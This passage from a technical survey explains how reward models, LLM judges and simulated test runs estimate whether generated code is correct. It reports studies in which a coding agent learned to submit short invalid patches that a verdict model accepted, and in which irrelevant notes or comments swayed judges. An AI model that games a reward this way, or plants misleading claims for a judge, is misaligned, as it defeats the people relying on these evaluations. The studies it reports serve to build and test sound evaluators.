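The builder chooses the margin *m*. With a margin of 0.2, a wrong program that scores 0.5 adds 0.3 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds nothing. Training therefore stops lowering a wrong program's score once it is below the margin. When the labels are pass ratios, *MATCH* rescales the cosine to between 0 and 1 and uses its squared difference from the pass ratio as the loss.

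Another layer sits between the encoders and the cosine. In the simpler version, a linear layer adjusts each vector separately, so the description's vector can be computed once and reused for every candidate. The alternative, cross-attention, lets the representation of each text depend on the other. In *MATCH*, scores from the linear layer agreed better with test results in all four languages tested when the researchers used the frozen encoders from Zhou and colleagues, even though cross-attention seems better suited to checking a program against the details of its task. Cross-attention was mostly better when they trained a general code encoder instead.

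Small bugs are still a problem for this design. One of the paper's examples is a Python function that should pick out words with a given number of consonants. The function removes only lowercase vowels, so it counts capital vowels as consonants. It fails its tests, but MATCH gives it a score of 0.774. The paper presents such scores as helpful to developers, who can easily fix a nearly correct program, but they are less helpful when nobody will look at the code before it runs.

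### Predicting the pass ratio

CodeScore predicts the pass ratio directly. Its input is one text containing the program and the reference solution, the task description or both. Dong and colleagues built it on UniXcoder, another small pretrained code model. A small network takes UniXcoder's vector for the first token, which serves as a summary of the whole input, and outputs the predicted pass ratio, *s*, and the probability, *p*, that the program runs on every test input without an error.

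If *r* is the actual pass ratio, the loss for a program that runs without errors is

$$L = (s - r)^2 - \log p$$

For a program that crashes, 1 − *p* replaces *p* in the second term. Suppose a program runs without errors and passes half its tests, and the model predicts a pass ratio of 0.7 and a 0.9 probability of running. The first term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the second is −log 0.9 = 0.105, for a total of 0.145. If the program had crashed, the second term would have been much larger, at −log 0.1 = 2.303, because the model gave a crash a probability of only 0.1.

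Dong and colleagues added the second term because a program that won't start and a program that runs but always gives the wrong answer both have a pass ratio of 0. Using the pass ratio alone doesn't train the model to distinguish them.

A single model handles inputs with a description, a reference, or both. When a training example includes both, training computes the loss three times, once for each format, and adds the results. This joint training improved agreement with test results for every format on all three datasets that Dong and colleagues used. The effect was largest on problems from APPS. There, a model trained only on inputs with both texts evidently didn't learn to use the extra information, since it did worse than models trained with just one of them. Its rank correlation with the true pass ratios was 0.54, where 1 means that the two put programs in the same order. Joint training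 raised the correlation to 0.70, the best result of any format.

Labeling the training data required running a lot of code. Dong and colleagues worked out the type of input each problem takes, generated new inputs of that type, and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. This increased the average APPS suite from 13 tests to 181. They then ran about 42 programs per problem, written by models such as Codex and CodeGen. Only about 3% of the 267,162 training examples passed every test, and the average pass ratio was 0.32, so CodeScore learned mostly from programs that were wrong to different degrees.

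### Learning from pairs

A reward model can learn from comparisons instead of absolute targets. Each training example is a pair of programs for the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and the model should give the correct one a higher score. The usual loss comes from a method for ranking by paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the correct program scores *r*⁺ and the incorrect one *r*⁻, the predicted probability that the correct program is the better one is

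$$P = \sigma(r^+ - r^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}$$

and the loss is −log *P*. Here are some examples:

| Score of correct program | Score of incorrect program | Difference | *P* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with strength 1 − *P*. This strength is 0.18 when the correct program leads by 1.5 points and 0.82 when it trails by 1.5, so pairs scored in the wrong order influence training the most.

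The top and bottom rows have the same loss even though their scores are 10 points apart, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and not as an absolute measuring device. Both programs in a pair answer the same problem, so adding 10 points to every score for that problem would not change the loss either. Training on pairs therefore does not make a score of 5 mean the same thing on two different problems. A positive score also does not mean that a program is correct. In CodeScaler, the reward model that Zhu and colleagues trained with this loss, incorrect programs averaged 3.77 and correct ones 10.94.

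Unlike a pairwise loss, a loss on individual programs fixes the scale of the scores. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) compares reward models trained on pairs with ones trained on the squared difference between σ(*r*) and a label of 1 for correct programs or 0 for incorrect ones. In the top row of the table, the squared difference would be 0.01 for the correct program but 0.39 for the incorrect one, because σ(0.5) is 0.62. Training on the squared difference would push the incorrect program's score well below zero, whereas the pairwise loss for the same two programs is already small.

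Zhu and colleagues collected CodeScaler's pairs while training another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with test results as its reward. This model wrote eight programs for each problem, and each pair matched a correct program, which passed every test, with an incorrect one, which failed at least one test. Problems that were much too easy or much too hard produced no pairs, because the model's programs all passed or all failed. The model improved throughout training, so its programs covered a wide range of quality. Zhu and colleagues discarded everything from the first 100 of the 250 training steps, which left 52,574 pairs. They used these to continue training Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters.

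A label marks a program as correct or incorrect without giving a reason, so the reward model can also learn from features that tend to accompany correct code but don't make it correct. Zhu and colleagues looked at 347 groups of programs in which CodeScaler scored an incorrect program highest. These incorrect programs were 28% longer than the correct programs that scored highest in other groups. Short correct programs tended to score too low. In one problem, the task is to find the fewest swaps of neighbouring balls that will move all the black ones to the right. A correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.97, while an incorrect one of 661 characters, which counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left, scored 7.53.

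### Answering YES or NO

The oldest trained design treats correctness as a classification problem. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 programs for each APPS training problem, ran them all, and recorded how each one failed as well as whether it passed. One version of their ranker, CodeRanker, sorts programs into 12 classes: correct, wrong output, and ten types of execution error, such as an undefined variable or a timeout. Another version divides wrong outputs by how they differ from the expected ones, for example in type or length. In both versions, a program's score is the predicted probability of the "correct" class.

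Inala and colleagues found that these rankers did better than one trained only on correct and wrong labels. When the best ranker chose among 100 Codex programs, the share of APPS validation problems solved with a single answer rose from 26% to 39.6%. On the test set, it rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%. The validation set was easier because it included only problems that Codex had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

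Predicting the type of crash is probably less useful now. Execution errors made up about 58% of the training programs from the smallest generator, GPT-Neo 125M, but about 36% of those from Codex. As generators improve, a larger share of failures are programs that run but give a wrong answer. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of predicting more than pass or fail to unit tests. Its model predicts whether a new test will run successfully, execute more of the code and catch more artificial bugs.

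SWE-RM (2025) uses a large language model as the classifier, with only two classes. Its input is the full record of a coding agent's work on an issue, including every command and its output, followed by the final patch. The model is prompted to judge whether the agent resolved the request and reply YES or NO. Shum and colleagues trained it with the usual language-model objective of raising the probability of the correct next token, which here is the one-word answer.

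The model's answer alone would put every patch into one of two groups. To get a finer score, Shum and colleagues read the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two words, *l*<sub>yes</sub> and *l*<sub>no</sub>, and compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(l_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(l_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(l_{\text{no}})}$$

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. The log probabilities are −0.511 and −1.609, and the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The formula ignores the other words and rescales the probabilities of YES and NO so they add up to 1.

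This is the same function σ as in the pairwise loss, applied to *l*<sub>yes</sub> − *l*<sub>no</sub>. The difference is now between two answers about one program instead of between two programs, so each score has its own label to match. A builder can therefore read the score as an estimated probability of success, though its reliability depends on the training data.

To build that data, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts by agents running Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4. Many were unresolved or incomplete, or contained faulty commands, and about 100,000 were usable. The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token.

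### Binary labels or pass ratios

A pass ratio may be a better label than a pass or fail because it contains more information. Dong and colleagues chose it for CodeScore because it reflects how similarly two programs behave. Binary labels would also have left little to learn from, since so few programs in their data were fully correct.

The extra information in a pass ratio can mislead, however. If a suite has 90 ordinary tests and 10 tests of difficult cases, a program that passes only the ordinary tests still scores 0.9. A function that always returns False can pass half the tests for a yes-or-no problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that pass ratios used as training rewards do not reliably indicate how close a program is to being fully correct.

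Zhu and colleagues compared strict and loose labels for reward models by training a second CodeScaler with looser labels. Any program that passed more than 70% of its tests could be the preferred program in a pair. They used each version to pick the best of eight programs, and also as the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base. The version with strict labels scored higher on average in both comparisons, with 42.88 against 42.41 for picking programs and 38.56 against 37.94 for training.

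These averages are inconclusive. For picking, strict labels were better on all four benchmarks, but by less than one point on each. For training, the whole advantage came from MBPP, where strict labels led by 4.8 points. On the other three benchmarks, all made up of competition problems, the looser labels led by an average of 0.8 points. The experiment also didn't test CodeScore's approach, because the looser version still learned from pairs rather than predicting a ratio. The result supports strict labels as a sensible default when there are enough correct programs, and it shows that a reward model can learn a graded score from them.

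### Which programs to train on

All the incorrect programs in CodeScaler's original pairs were genuine attempts at the problem. A model that generates code for a reward could exploit this by submitting a polished solution to some other problem, which the reward model has never learned to reject. Zhu and colleagues therefore added mismatched examples, in which the incorrect program is a solution written for a different, randomly chosen problem. They compared three amounts:

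| Share of mismatched examples | Average score of mismatched code | AUC on a mixed test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.87 | 0.911 |
| 30% | −14.85 | 0.990 |
| 50% | −17.45 | 0.990 |

CodeScaler uses 30% mismatched examples, since the higher share didn't improve AUC further. The improvement is narrower than it looks because the test set also included mismatched code, and even plain text similarity can separate solutions to different problems fairly well. The table supports using mismatched examples to protect against irrelevant answers, but it doesn't show that they help separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, which is harder.

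Builders must also decide how many correct and incorrect examples to include. Incorrect programs are usually more plentiful, and Inala and colleagues had between 5 and 40 of them for each correct one. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio while keeping the total amount of data fixed, then scored 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Correct to incorrect examples | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32 accuracy, Flash | Best-of-32 accuracy, Max |
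|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The ratio had little effect on how often the top-ranked attempt was correct, but a large effect on calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency of success. Shum and colleagues chose 2:1, the highest ratio their supply of correct attempts allowed.

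Part of the explanation is probably that with a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training attempts are correct, so the model learns that success is rare. Its predictions are then too low for Flash, which solves 51.6% of the tasks in one attempt, and Max, which solves 67.0%. If so, 2:1 isn't a universal rule, and a builder whose generator seldom succeeds might need a lower ratio. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 2:1 also beat 1:1 for Flash, even though 1:1 is closer to Flash's success rate.

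If only the proportion of correct programs differs between training and use, a developer can correct the scores without retraining. For example, if the training data had one correct program for every eight incorrect ones, and the mix in use is even, the developer multiplies the predicted odds of correctness by 8. A score of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, becomes odds of 8 to 3, or about 0.73. The correction doesn't change how the programs rank.

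The source of the training attempts also matters. Shum and colleagues trained reward models on attempts by the same agent they would later score, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and on a mixture. For Flash, the mixture gave the lowest calibration error and the highest best-of-32 accuracy. For Max, training only on its own attempts gave better results on both measures. The mixture had the highest AUC for both agents.

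The two reward models described earlier, which were equally good at picking patches but very different as training rewards, also differed in these choices. Both learned from 20,000 attempts. The one that supported steady improvement had a 2:1 ratio and attempts from several models and datasets, while the one that led to collapse had a 1:4 ratio and only Claude's attempts on a single dataset. Because several things differed at once, the comparison can't show which was responsible.

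A predictor trained once on stored programs may also become outdated as the code-writing model changes. To address this, *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains the two models together on the same test runs. The predictor forecasts pass or fail and writes a short diagnosis. The code-writing model uses this feedback only when the forecasts agree with the actual test results on the current group of programs.

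### Errors in the tests become errors in the predictor

Zhu and colleagues give an example of how a bad label arises. A problem in rStarCoder, a dataset of problems and tests written by language models, asks for the number of ways to plant a flowerbed so that it has exactly *n* flowers of the same type in a row. The description allows *n* to be as large as 30, but the tests stop at 9. One solution tries every arrangement, following roughly 33,000 paths when *n* is 9 and about 10<sup>17</sup> when *n* is 30. It passes every test but is too slow to be usable when *n* is 30, so a reward model trained on that result would learn to favour a program that fails on inputs the problem allows.

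To see how much test quality matters, Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on programs for KodCode, a dataset in which GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests. CodeScaler's labels come from DeepCoder, which keeps a problem only if it has at least five tests and an official solution passes them all. They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base on a third dataset. The model trained with the DeepCoder version scored 15.95 on CodeForces problems, against 11.58 with the KodCode version, and also scored higher on the other two benchmarks they report. The two datasets also contain different problems, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

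Test-based labels can also be wrong for repository tasks. Shum and colleagues describe labelling each attempt with the fail-to-pass tests. If they didn't also use the pass-to-pass tests, a patch that fixed the issue but broke another feature would be labelled correct. Weak tests, like those SWE-ABS exposed in SWE-bench Verified, would add more incorrect patches to the positive examples.

Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no agent had solved, because overly strict tests or vague descriptions often caused these failures. This filter also removes fair but difficult tasks, and it can't detect weak tests, which produce many apparent successes. The researchers expect a large and varied dataset to help the model learn despite the remaining noise. That is plausible for random errors, such as those from flaky tests, which tend to average out, but not for errors that follow a pattern. If the test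 suites consistently leave out large inputs, slow programs will consistently receive positive labels, and more data of the same kind will only increase the predictor's confidence that they are correct.

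## Asking a language model to judge code or simulate its tests

Unlike a reward model, which returns only a number, an LLM judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so it can trace an example input through the code. It may also need no training for the task, since a general-purpose model will usually attempt to judge a program when prompted. However, it generates far more text per program, and its verdict is coarser, usually "correct" or "incorrect", a mark out of five, or a choice between two programs.

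Terry Yue Zhuo's *ICE-Score* (2023) was an early metric of this kind. It prompted GPT-3.5 with a task description, a program and a list of criteria to get a score from 0 to 4. Zhuo found that the scores agreed with test results better than text similarity did, though text similarity agrees with them poorly.

### Judging one program from its description

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, set a harder test for the models of that period. They checked the test suites of 460 Java and Python tasks from the CoderEval benchmark, then dropped 59 tasks because the reference solution failed the tests and 27 more because an empty function or a one-line dummy passed.

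Eight models wrote solutions to the remaining 374 tasks. The same models then judged all these solutions and the human-written originals, a total of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. Each judge received the description, the function's signature and the program, but no tests or reference solution.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall:

| Language | Correct programs it accepted | Incorrect programs it accepted |
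|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% |
| Python | 46% | 35% |

A judge that ignored the code would accept the same share of both groups, so the gap between the columns shows how well GPT-4-turbo tells them apart. The gap is 22 percentage points for Java and 11 for Python. Three of the smaller models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, showed almost no agreement with the tests. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

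Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the mistakes from all eight judges. When a judge accepted a faulty program, it had most often (37%) missed a bug, such as the lack of a null check that the description explicitly required. In another 32% it lacked information about other code in the project that the function needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. When a judge rejected a working program, the most common reason (33%) was an invented fault: it criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported that an existing feature was missing.

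### Choosing between two programs

Judges improved a great deal once developers trained models to reason at length before answering, according to *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competitive programming problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge had to pick the correct one. For most judges, the prompt asked the model to write its own solution first and then compare both answers with it.

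The pairs cover three tasks. In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs. In code repair, it also sees a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two fixes. In test generation, it chooses between two tests, each an input with its expected output. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and random guessing would score 50%. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Reasons at length | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
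|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B, trained as a judge | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model | No | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% |

Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B on all three tasks, although it is about a ninth of the size and had no special training as a judge. Such training seems to have made one model worse. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 67.7%, but RM-R1-32B, a version of it with further training as a judge, averaged 62.6%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that data for training judges contains too little code and mostly reflects general human preferences.

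AceCodeRM-32B's low scores don't show that reward models in general perform near chance. That model was trained on programs written by GPT-4o, while the programs in these pairs come from stronger models and contain subtler mistakes. The benchmark also omits later reward models such as CodeScaler.

Judges do much worse when the mistakes are subtler. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues collected five programs per problem and counted a judge as successful only if it preferred the correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 42.5% of the time on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly on Gemini's programs, falling from 73.5% to 44.3%, which suggests that Gemini's wrong programs are harder for any judge to recognise, rather than that a model can't see its own errors.

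Comparing programs also worked better than scoring them separately. When judges scored each program from 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 39.5% of pairs, the lower score in 11.4%, and the same score in 49.2%. If ties were broken at random, it would pick the correct program 64.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% when it judged both programs together. But comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

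### Verdicts that depend on presentation

A judge's verdict on a program often depends on where the program appears in the prompt. In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour whichever answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first in code generation and second in code repair, so no single order would be best for both tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Judging each pair in both orders at least exposes the problem, because a judge that changes its choice has no stable preference.

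The text around the code also affects a judge's accuracy. When judging generated code, 12 models averaged 69.3% accuracy on code without comments, 70.3% with the comments left in, and 71.4% on the full response, including the explanation. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the judge the full response, but their best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored higher on commented code (82.0%) than on full responses (80.6%). An explanation can help a judge follow the program, but it can also lead the judge to accept a faulty one.

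Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how easily irrelevant claims can sway a judge. They took pairs of answers for the same three tasks and changed only the instructions around them. They tested twelve cues. One was the order of the answers, and most of the others were short notes favouring the first answer. One note described it as a refined revision of the second, another said that 90% of developers preferred its style, and others attributed it to a well-known model or to the judge's own model family.

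Several of these notes moved verdicts towards the answer they favoured. Accuracy rose when that answer was correct and fell, sometimes steeply, when it wasn't. The largest change for a closed GPT model came from a note about rich formatting and entertaining trivia, which lowered accuracy on test generation from 77.46% to 62.51%. The other two judges were small open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The general-purpose one gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time, and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

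Model names, votes and earlier verdicts are easy to keep out of a prompt, and anyone building a judge should remove them. Claims inside the program are harder to deal with. A comment saying that a function handles all edge cases may be true, and removing all comments also removes information that helped most judges in CodeJudgeBench.

A model's verdict can change when code is rewritten without changing its behaviour. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct programs that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had accepted and made two new versions of each. One contained an injected bug, and the other behaved identically but had a change such as a renamed variable or a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but also 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since the experiment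 didn't measure how often the verdict changes when the same program is judged again.

A model's preference for its own code seems to be a smaller problem. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java methods more than those of other models, but the effect size was negligible. The human-written Java methods all passed their tests, yet GPT-4-turbo accepted only 53% of them, compared with 72% of all passing methods. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. Task difficulty may also contribute, since the human solutions cover every task, including any that the models failed to solve.

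### Training a judge with test results

Specially trained judges did poorly in CodeJudgeBench, which leaves open whether training on code would work better. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied this in *Aletheia* using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. Each training example is a programming problem with two to five programs written by the same model, exactly one of which passes every test. The judge writes its reasoning and picks one program. It earns 1 point if it picks the correct program, 0 if it picks another, and −1 if its answer is in the wrong format. Random guessing would be right 32% of the time on average.

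This training is expensive, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed one component at a time to see which ones matter. They did this for judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters:

- **Fresh answers.** In the full method, the judge learns from answers written by its current version, which means generating new ones throughout training. This mattered most for small judges, and its value shrank as they grew.
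- **Written reasoning.** Long reasoning before the verdict did little for small judges but was essential at 14 billion parameters. It helped most when the incorrect programs were nearly right.
- **Wrong answers.** Learning from failed answers as well as successful ones helped judges of every size pick the best program, and it kept training stable for the larger ones.

The largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, can be trained more cheaply with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a stored collection of better and worse answers and so doesn't need new ones. When it wrote out its reasoning, a judge trained this way performed about as well as one trained with the full method, at less than a fifth of the cost. The full method was worth the extra cost only when the judge had to be as accurate as possible on programs from stronger models or on programs edited to mislead it.

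The training lists were easy because their incorrect programs passed at most half the tests. One evaluation set was much harder because its incorrect programs passed 70% to 90%. Even on that set, fresh answers did not help enough to justify generating them. It is less clear whether these patterns hold for models with more than 14 billion parameters, which probably include most of the strongest judges.

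### Requiring evidence for every claim

A judge can also improve without training if its instructions prevent it from guessing. Ugare and Chandra (*Agentic Code Reasoning*, 2026) tried this at Meta on patches for SWE-bench Verified. They gave the judge two patches for the same issue and asked whether the project's test suite would report the same passes and failures for both. If one is the reference patch, which passes every test, this amounts to asking whether the other does too.

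The judge is an agent that can search and read the repository for up to 100 steps. It can't run the project's code, because the dependencies aren't installed, and it can't look at the commit history. It can run its own small scripts to check how Python behaves.

In the ordinary version, the agent reasons however it likes and answers yes or no. In the other version, it has to fill in a template that Ugare and Chandra call a certificate:

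1. Define equivalence as identical test results for both patches.
2. State what each patch changes and what the fail-to-pass tests check.
3. For each relevant test, trace the code with the first patch and predict a pass or a failure, then do the same with the second patch.
4. Name a test on which the patches differ, or explain why no such test exists.
5. Draw the conclusion from the definition.

They describe this as semi-formal reasoning. It has the structure of a proof but is written in ordinary language, and no software checks it.

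One example is a Django bug in displaying years before 1000 as two digits. The first patch returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and the second returns `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. With ordinary reasoning, the agent assumed `format` was Python's built-in function. For the year 476, that function would give "0476", whose last two characters are "76". The second patch also gives "76", so the agent declared the patches equivalent.

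With the template, the agent had to trace the call, so it looked up where `format` is defined. The file containing the patched code defines its own `format` function at line 340, and Python uses a function defined in the file before a built-in one. Django's version takes a date and treats "d" as the day of the month. Here it receives the number 476, which has no day, so the program crashes. The first patch therefore fails the test, and the second passes.

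Ugare and Chandra built a deliberately difficult set of 170 pairs, including patches that look alike but differ in whether they pass. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5:

| | Ordinary reasoning | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same test results | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Pairs with different test results | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| All pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

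The percentages fit a set of 100 pairs with the same results and 70 with different ones. On those numbers, the template produced 18 more correct verdicts, 15 of them on equivalent pairs. So it did more to stop the agent from seeing differences that didn't matter than to help it find hidden bugs like the one in Django. In about 12 of the 19 remaining errors, the agent failed to notice that one patch was broken.

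In a second experiment, which is closer to practical use, the judge compared reference patches with 200 patches written by an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. Half of the 200 were correct, a proportion that is rare in real use.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
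| Agent with ordinary reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Access to the repository barely helped Opus 4.5 until the template made the agent use it thoroughly. The agent took about 38 steps per patch with the template and 20 without it. The 6-point gain from adding the template represents only 12 patches, but Sonnet 4.5 gained 7 points from the same change.

The 93% figure depends on information that a judge often won't have. The agent saw the reference patch, the code of the fail-to-pass tests and the rest of the test suite, so its task was to predict the results of known tests. Ugare and Chandra announce an extension to cases without test code but give no results. The closest figures are 86.0% and 80.0%, from single calls in which the judge saw the reference patch but no tests. Having a reference patch helps a great deal by itself, since measuring how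 similar the two patches are as text gave 73%, although Ugare and Chandra chose the cutoff that worked best on these same patches.

Claude Opus 4.5 is also one of the models that OpenAI found could recall some SWE-bench fixes. That probably matters less for judging patches than for writing them, because the judge receives the fix anyway.

With the template, the agent still made three kinds of error. Sometimes it assumed what a function did instead of tracing it to the end as instructed. Sometimes the behaviour depended on an outside library whose source wasn't available, and the agent guessed from the function's name. In other cases it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would detect it.

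A filled-in template can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In another of the paper's experiments, Opus 4.5 was asked whether a check in a program was necessary. It traced five functions, found a case that the check would catch, and concluded that the check was needed, but it missed that later code already handled that case. The template also didn't help every model on every task. When the models had to find the faulty lines behind 90 Java bugs, the template raised the share of bugs that Opus 4.5 fully located within five guesses from 43.3% to 47.8%, but Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

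Software could check some of the reasoning. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, used program analysis tools to check the steps of an agent's argument. On 20 questions about whether two programs were equivalent, the check caught 6 of the agent's 8 wrong answers. The sample is tiny, but the approach directly addresses convincing but false claims.

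### Simulating a test run

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) used simulated test runs to train coding agents without a container for each repository. The agent searches and edits real files, since this needs no special environment, but language models simulate anything that would require running the project's code. One model predicts the output of commands the agent issues while it works, and another predicts the final test results.

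The model that predicts the final results receives a great deal of privileged information, which the coding agent never sees:

- the reference patch;
- an analysis of the bug and its fix by another model, GLM-4.6, which had read the reference patch and the changes to the tests;
- the code of the tests, with lists of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

The model also gets the issue, the agent's patch and the test command. It writes its reasoning, then a report of which tests pass and fail, and finally a 1 if every required test passes or a 0 otherwise. Its instructions include comparing the agent's patch with the reference patch, so it partly does the same job as Ugare and Chandra's judge.

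To train it, Sun and colleagues ran agents in real containers and recorded the actual test results, keeping equal numbers of successes and failures. The recordings contain no reasoning, so they gave a larger model the true result and had it write reasoning that led there, as if the result had not been provided. Another model then removed reasoning that was invalid or leaked the result. They used the remaining examples, about 21,000, to train versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

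They compared the verdicts with real test runs on patches for SWE-bench Verified. They also tested two general models that had only a prompt and no special training:

| Model | Verdicts that matched the tests | Accepted patches that were correct | Correct patches that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 74.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
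| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |

These figures imply that about 55% of the patches were correct, so a model that accepted every patch would agree with the tests 55% of the time. They also imply that the 72-billion-parameter model accepted about 27% of the incorrect patches. That model scored only 0.2 points higher than GLM-4.7, so training brought an older model level with a newer one but not clearly beyond it.

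Ugare and Chandra's 93% is much higher, even though both judges saw the reference patch and the tests. The two studies used different patches, so the gap doesn't fairly compare the methods. Still, Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5, and its agent could open any file in the repository. SWE-World's model had only the text it was given, so it could check a function like Django's `format` only if that text included it.

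With 4,000 training examples, written reasoning raised the accuracy of the model's predicted verdicts from 57.8% to 71.2%. Reasoning mattered even more when Sun and colleagues used the verdicts as training rewards. When the model gave verdicts without reasoning, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter after about 20 steps, because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the model wrongly accepted. When the model did reason, training stayed stable, and the agent's score in real tests rose from 52.0% to 55.0%.

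Sun and colleagues also had the 32-billion-parameter model choose the best of eight attempts at each issue, which raised the score from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. The comparison is uneven because the earlier verifiers score the record of an agent's work, while SWE-World's model, according to the paper, also receives the reference patch and the tests. A developer with a new issue has no reference patch, and one who already had the tests and a working environment could run them. The method therefore can't be expected to repeat the 68.2% on new issues.

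Simulated command output was less reliable as feedback while an agent was working. An agent running MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when its commands ran in real containers, 60.2% when the 72-billion-parameter model predicted the output, and 55.2% when the 32-billion-parameter version did. When Lin and colleagues stopped commercial agents from running code, the agents lost only about one percentage point. The agents and models differ, but the comparison suggests that false feedback may harm an agent more than no feedback.

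## Measuring agreement with test results

Reward models, LLM judges and simulated test runs all make mistakes, so anyone relying on one needs to know how well its scores agree with real test results. Researchers check this by scoring a set of programs with the metric, running the same programs on tests, and comparing the results. They summarize the comparison with one or more standard measures, and a metric can do well on one measure and badly on another.

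### Six measures on one example

Suppose a model writes five programs for one problem. The tests give each program a pass ratio, and a learned metric gives each one a score:

| Program | Pass ratio | Metric's score | Rank by tests | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.30 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |

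Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when you plot scores against pass ratios. If *x* is a program's pass ratio, *y* is its score, and a bar marks an average, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

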